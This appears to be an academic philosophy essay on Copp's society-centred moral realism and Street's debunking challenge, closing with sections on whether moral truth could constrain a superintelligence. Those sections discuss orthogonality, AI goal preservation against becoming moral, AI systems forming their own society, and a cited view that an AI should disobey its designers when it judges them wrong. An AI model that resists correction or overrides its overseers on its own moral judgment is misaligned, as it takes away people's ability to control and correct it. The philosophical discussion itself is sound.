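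That seems too harsh. The book's author could write anything about its accuracy, whereas biologists using their eyes could have discovered that eyes are unreliable, and they have discovered many illusions. Passing a test that one could have failed is some evidence of reliability. Copp's theory faces a modest test of this kind, because even if moral truths depend on social needs, the norms that spread might have been mostly ones that ruined societies. His reply is therefore less trivial than an inventory of furniture. But this test checks our beliefs only against the truth as Copp describes it, so it cannot show that his description is correct.

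Berker recommends that realists "divide and conquer". They can admit that evolution misled us about some things, perhaps including the belief that incest is inherently wrong, and use a third-factor response for others, such as the belief that our own pain is to be avoided. They can also treat judgements about what makes an act right or wrong as products of a general ability to reason about what depends on what. This last suggestion is the most useful to Copp, because the society-centred theory is such a judgement. Street's adaptive link account does not easily explain why anyone would believe the theory, since holding views about truth-grounding standards didn't make our ancestors better parents or allies. Still, Copp presumably tests the theory against convictions such as the wrongness of torture, and those may well have an evolutionary history.

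### How binding is a morality of social needs?

Copp had already addressed morality's binding force in *Morality in a Natural World*. There he accepts that philosophers should abandon moral naturalism if someone shows that it can't accommodate the normativity of moral thought, meaning its power to guide action. He aims to explain that power without compromising realism. In his 2012 article, he describes the normativity of moral facts as one of their natural features.

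Philosophers disagree about how strong this normativity is. In *Moral Naturalism and Three Grades of Normativity*, Copp distinguishes three grades and asks of each whether morality has it and whether a naturalist could explain it. His conclusion is provisional but optimistic. Morality has generic normativity, the weakest grade, simply because moral claims concern what people are required or permitted to do. Etiquette has it too. Morality has motivational normativity if accepting a moral requirement tends to move people to comply, and authoritative normativity if moral requirements give people genuine reasons, which they could not rationally ignore.

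The society-centred theory explains generic normativity well, because it holds that the truth of moral claims depends on the status of standards, and standards are requirements. It explains motivation less completely, because someone can believe that torture is wrong without subscribing to the ban, as the official in the example does. She understands the moral facts but is not moved by them.

Street is concerned with authoritative normativity, and the three grades clarify the problem here without solving it. Copp can say that the official has a moral reason to refrain, but this may mean only that moral standards require her to. If he adds that she is irrational to ignore them, he needs to explain which standards of rationality are correct and why they require people to care about a society's needs. If those standards bind everyone regardless of their attitudes, Street can ask how creatures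 like us came to know them. Defending morality's authority would thus bring back the charge of begging the question.

Copp could instead give up strong authority and deny that he has thereby given up realism. Berker thinks it is a mistake to build reasons simpliciter into the definition of realism. A philosopher might believe in facts about what we objectively ought to do and about what we ought to do given our evidence, while denying that there is any further fact about what we ought to do full stop. It would be strange to call this philosopher an antirealist. If realism does not require reasons simpliciter, Copp is a realist. His theory does make some moral truths depend partly on attitudes, because the best code also furthers a society's non-moral values. But a society's need for physical safety or peace does not depend on whether anyone approves of it, and realism requires only that some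 moral truths are independent of attitudes.

Williamson (2021) argues in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* that realism in Street's sense is much easier to defend than she supposes. He assumes that two sentences express the same state of affairs if they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. Suppose that torturing for fun is necessarily wrong. Then "torturing for fun is wrong" is true in every possible circumstance, as is "7 is prime", so both express the same state of affairs. Since 7 would be prime whatever anyone valued, this state of affairs is an evaluative fact that is independent of our attitudes.

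One might object that this is really a fact about numbers. But if Street counts a fact as evaluative only when no non-evaluative sentence is true in the same circumstances, then no necessary moral truth will count, and her definition will exclude some of the realist's best examples. Williamson admits that his framework is controversial, but he argues that Street must either refute it or show that realists who accept it face a problem.

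Copp could not use Williamson's example as it stands, because he thinks moral truths are metaphysically contingent. If torture is wrong only because of what societies happen to need, its wrongness is not the same state of affairs as 7 being prime. But the society-centred theory itself, if true, is presumably a necessary truth about what makes acts wrong, and Williamson's argument would apply to it.

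Williamson also discusses Street's two communities that use "good" for different natural properties. He repeats the discussion in his book *Good as Usual* (2025). Clarke-Doane (2026) reports in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that Williamson asks there why the communities' lack of disagreement should show that they are not both stating mind-independent truths. Our attitudes may determine which property "good" picks out, but our conventions also determine which number "2" stands for, and that doesn't make physics depend on our conventions. One of the properties might also mark a more natural division in the world than the other. If this is right, Copp need not worry that another community could use "wrong" for something that has nothing to do with social needs.

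But it does not help him with Horn's question. Williamson sets epistemology aside because, he says, Street does not focus on it. This is surprising, since half of her dilemma is about whether our evaluative beliefs could be true other than by luck. A fact can be as independent of us as the primeness of 7 even if evolution gave us no means of discovering it. The official's indifference also remains a problem. Clarke-Doane accepts Williamson's reply about truth, but argues that knowing what we ought to do would still not settle what to do.

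## Could moral truth constrain a superintelligence's goals?

A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, might know every moral truth and still pursue a goal that leads to our extinction, just as an official might know that torture is wrong and not care. Some philosophers doubt this because they expect such an intelligent system to work out what is right and act on it.

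Copp's theory bears on this hope because it is an account of what moral truths are and how one might investigate them. Nobody seems to have applied his 2008 reply to AI, so its implications for artificial agents have to be inferred, and Copp might not accept every step. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) say that work on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems appropriate values, had not discussed evolutionary debunking arguments. They discuss Street's argument but cite Copp only in a footnote, for his 2019 article.

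### The orthogonality thesis

The usual reason for thinking that a superintelligence could have terrible goals is the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". For example, a superintelligence might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and value everything else only as a means to that.

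Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This makes the thesis easier to defend than it may sound. He allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, but a system could be a superb planner and still lack some faculty that full comprehension requires. He also does not rely on Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a system might have desires strong enough to override them, or it might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

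The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Someone could accept either version and still expect the systems people actually build to turn out decent.

### From moral truth to moral conduct

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines an objection to the orthogonality thesis and credits Olle Häggström with raising it. If there are knowable objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them. If moral internalism is also true, so that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards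 internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share who hold both views is probably smaller than these figures suggest. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström calls all the premises highly contested.

The objection also assumes that the moral truths apply to the system. Moral truths that depend on what a society needs may not apply to humans and machines alike, as mathematical truths do. The objection therefore has four steps: there are moral truths, the system can find them, they apply to its own conduct, and knowing them changes its final goals. If Copp's theory is correct, it establishes the first step and supports the second, but it complicates the third and does little to support the fourth.

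### Finding out what societies need

If an act is wrong because the best code for a society forbids it, a capable system could study wrongness empirically, comparing societies with different rules about torture and modeling the effects of untried codes. It might therefore get closer to the ideal code than any human society has through cultural evolution. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) describes a similar approach, in which an AI infers moral facts from measures of health, happiness and social welfare, but warns that this might not capture the full meaning of moral goodness.

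However, the system would have to accept Copp's theory before it could do this research. If it accepted hedonistic utilitarianism instead, it would measure pleasure and pain, and might reach different verdicts even with equally good data. *The Specification Trap*, a 2025 paper, argues more generally that if moral realism is true, alignment becomes a problem of estimating the right values, but we would still need to know which realist theory is correct and how to tell whether an estimate had succeeded.

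A system that starts with roughly true moral beliefs could use them to choose between theories. Copp's four-stage history gives a reason to think humans are in this position, but it doesn't carry over to a system that gets its values from training. A language model learns from human writing, so it may inherit whatever accuracy human morality has, along with the biases. Developers then shape its values further. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company intends Claude to have. This further training may improve on what a model inherits if the developers have good moral judgement, but it differs from the last stage of Copp's history, in which norms spread because they helped societies hold together. Training favours the judgements that developers reward, whether or not they are true, so a critic could give an adaptive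 link account of a model's morality too.

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who directs a programme on safe AI at the British research agency ARIA, is more hopeful. According to the forum post *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he increasingly thinks that some systems already have good enough values for further reflection to keep them aligned. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview that covers his views on moral realism, puts his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. His hope closely resembles quasi-tracking, since it also requires only a good enough starting point. It faces the same difficulty, because a system can test its values only against other values from the same training.

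Agreement between AI systems would not show that they had found moral truth, because developers train many of them on much the same text. Human moral views can also converge for reasons other than their truth. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that societies have converged on liberal values partly because many people gain from them and partly because prosperity and safety make empathy easier. He concludes that this convergence supports neither realism nor antirealism.

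Reflection might also lead a system away from good values. Dale and Saad point out that a system that behaves well in training could change its values when it later meets an evolutionary debunking argument. They doubt that developers could prevent this by removing such arguments from the training data, because the premises are scattered across biology and philosophy, and a capable system could reconstruct the reasoning. A system might even infer from the missing arguments that someone had hidden a good reason to change its values. A system with human-like values could answer Street and keep most of its values if Copp is right, but if Horn is right, it would have no good answer and its next values would be hard to predict.

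### Whose society?

Suppose an AI system runs the hospitals and power stations of a human society. A moral code that let it kill patients to save electricity would serve that society's needs badly. Copp's theory therefore implies that killing them is wrong relative to that society, whatever the system thinks.

If many AI systems ran their own factories, depended on each other and needed nothing from people, they might form a society with needs of its own. Copp holds that all societies have the same needs, but his examples, such as physical integrity, fit creatures that have one body each and cannot replace it. For systems that can restore themselves from backups, keeping individual machines intact might matter less than reliable power and protection from tampering. They would presumably still need rules for dealing with each other, but their best code would protect humans only if doing so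 served the systems' needs. Humans would then be in the position of the weak neighbours in the earlier problem of a powerful society that exploits them. Lu similarly doubts that theories which ground moral facts in human biology, psychology or social practices extend straightforwardly to AI.

On Gampel's reading of Copp, the needs of a society that includes both humans and AI systems would settle moral disagreements between them. This would protect us while the two groups depended on each other enough to form one society, but the protection would weaken as AI systems came to need us less, which is when we would most want it. Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) attaches a similar condition to the idea that AI systems might come to share our norms by convergent evolution, the process that gave sharks and dolphins similar bodies. Any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing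 members of its own group, but Sekatskaya expects AI systems to share human values in this way only if they live in a society where cooperation stays mutually beneficial.

A single superintelligence that belonged to no society would not face the problem of sociality, so there might be no moral truths relative to it. It could still act wrongly relative to our society, but it could agree that it was doing so and ask why our moral code should matter to it.

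### Does knowing settle what to do?

Clarke-Doane argues that no fact about what one ought to do can answer that kind of question. Suppose one community uses "ought" for a property that applies to killing one person to save five, and a second community uses a similar word, "ought-twin", for a property that applies to letting the five die. Both communities speak truly. A visitor who learns everything about both properties knows that she ought to kill the one person and ought-twin not to, but she still has to decide which to follow. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought doesn't help, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin.

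It also doesn't help if one of the properties marks a deeper division in nature. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one of them happens to like foods that contain a particular chemical element. We would not conclude that this community has better taste.

Perhaps the strongest reply is that there is no gap to fill, because knowing what one ought to do just is settling what to do. If someone says "I ought to do this, all things considered, but shall I?", we may suspect that they haven't made up their mind about what they ought to do. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If it is a further fact that such knowledge settles the question, then settling will have a twin, and the visitor must choose again. If calling the question settled expresses a commitment, then that commitment, rather than any fact, settles it.

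This argument may prove too much. Clarke-Doane applies it to every kind of "ought", including what we ought to believe, so knowing what the evidence supports would not settle what to believe either. Few of us feel that free to set evidence aside. But this is little reassurance about AI, because a system that ignored morality might still plan as well as ever, while one that ignored evidence would soon predict badly and so be less intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

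Railton questions that contrast. He suggests that the capacities to respond to evidence and to ethically relevant features may develop together, so that removing one would damage the other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung replies that skill in moral reasoning is different from having moral goals. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and care only about paperclips. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, and some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could also develop under almost any reward. If they couldn't, the orthogonality thesis might still be true but would matter less in practice.

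Dung shows that internalism doesn't guarantee that moral truth would constrain a superintelligence's goals. Some people speak fluently about morality but feel no pull to act on it, and internalists reply that these people aren't making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism would then imply only that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

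Clarke-Doane's argument is about deliberation, so it doesn't predict what a machine would do. Bostrom's account of goal preservation is more useful for that. An agent normally judges a proposed change to its final goals by the goals it has now, so a system that wants only paperclips has a reason to avoid becoming moral, since it would then make fewer paperclips. The same reasoning can protect good goals. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies, and thinks that people with a moral sense would refuse it even for a reward. A system that already cared about people might likewise decline to delete that concern.

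Street's own view leads to a similar result. If an agent's reasons depend on its attitudes, a perfectly coherent paperclip maximiser has conclusive reason to make paperclips, provided it makes judgements about reasons at all. A less coherent system could still learn through reflection that it was mistaken by its own standards. But it would have no independent moral truth to discover, and its deepest attitudes would depend on its training, much as those of Street's lion-like species would depend on its evolution.

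### Making moral truth the goal

Designers could try to supply the missing motive to act morally. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) quotes a proposal by Bostrom to have a superintelligence do what is morally right, on the assumption that it could understand morality better than we do. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since the system would follow moral truth only because its designers had given it that goal. Such a system might then disobey its designers. Sekatskaya argues that an AI that discovered a conflict between its instructions and objective morality would have a duty to disobey, and *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) warns that artificial moral agents might not share our values.

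Copp's theory would give such a system something definite to investigate, but it might also prevent the system from acting on what it found. Under Bostrom's fallback, a system that judged it sufficiently probable that there are "no suitable non-relative truths about moral rightness" would either shut down or do what humanity would want if we were more the people we wished we were. Copp holds that moral truths are relative to societies, so a system that accepted his theory might well trigger the fallback. To avoid this, the designers would have to specify which society's needs the system should serve, and they would then be making one of the most important moral choices that the proposal leaves to the machine.
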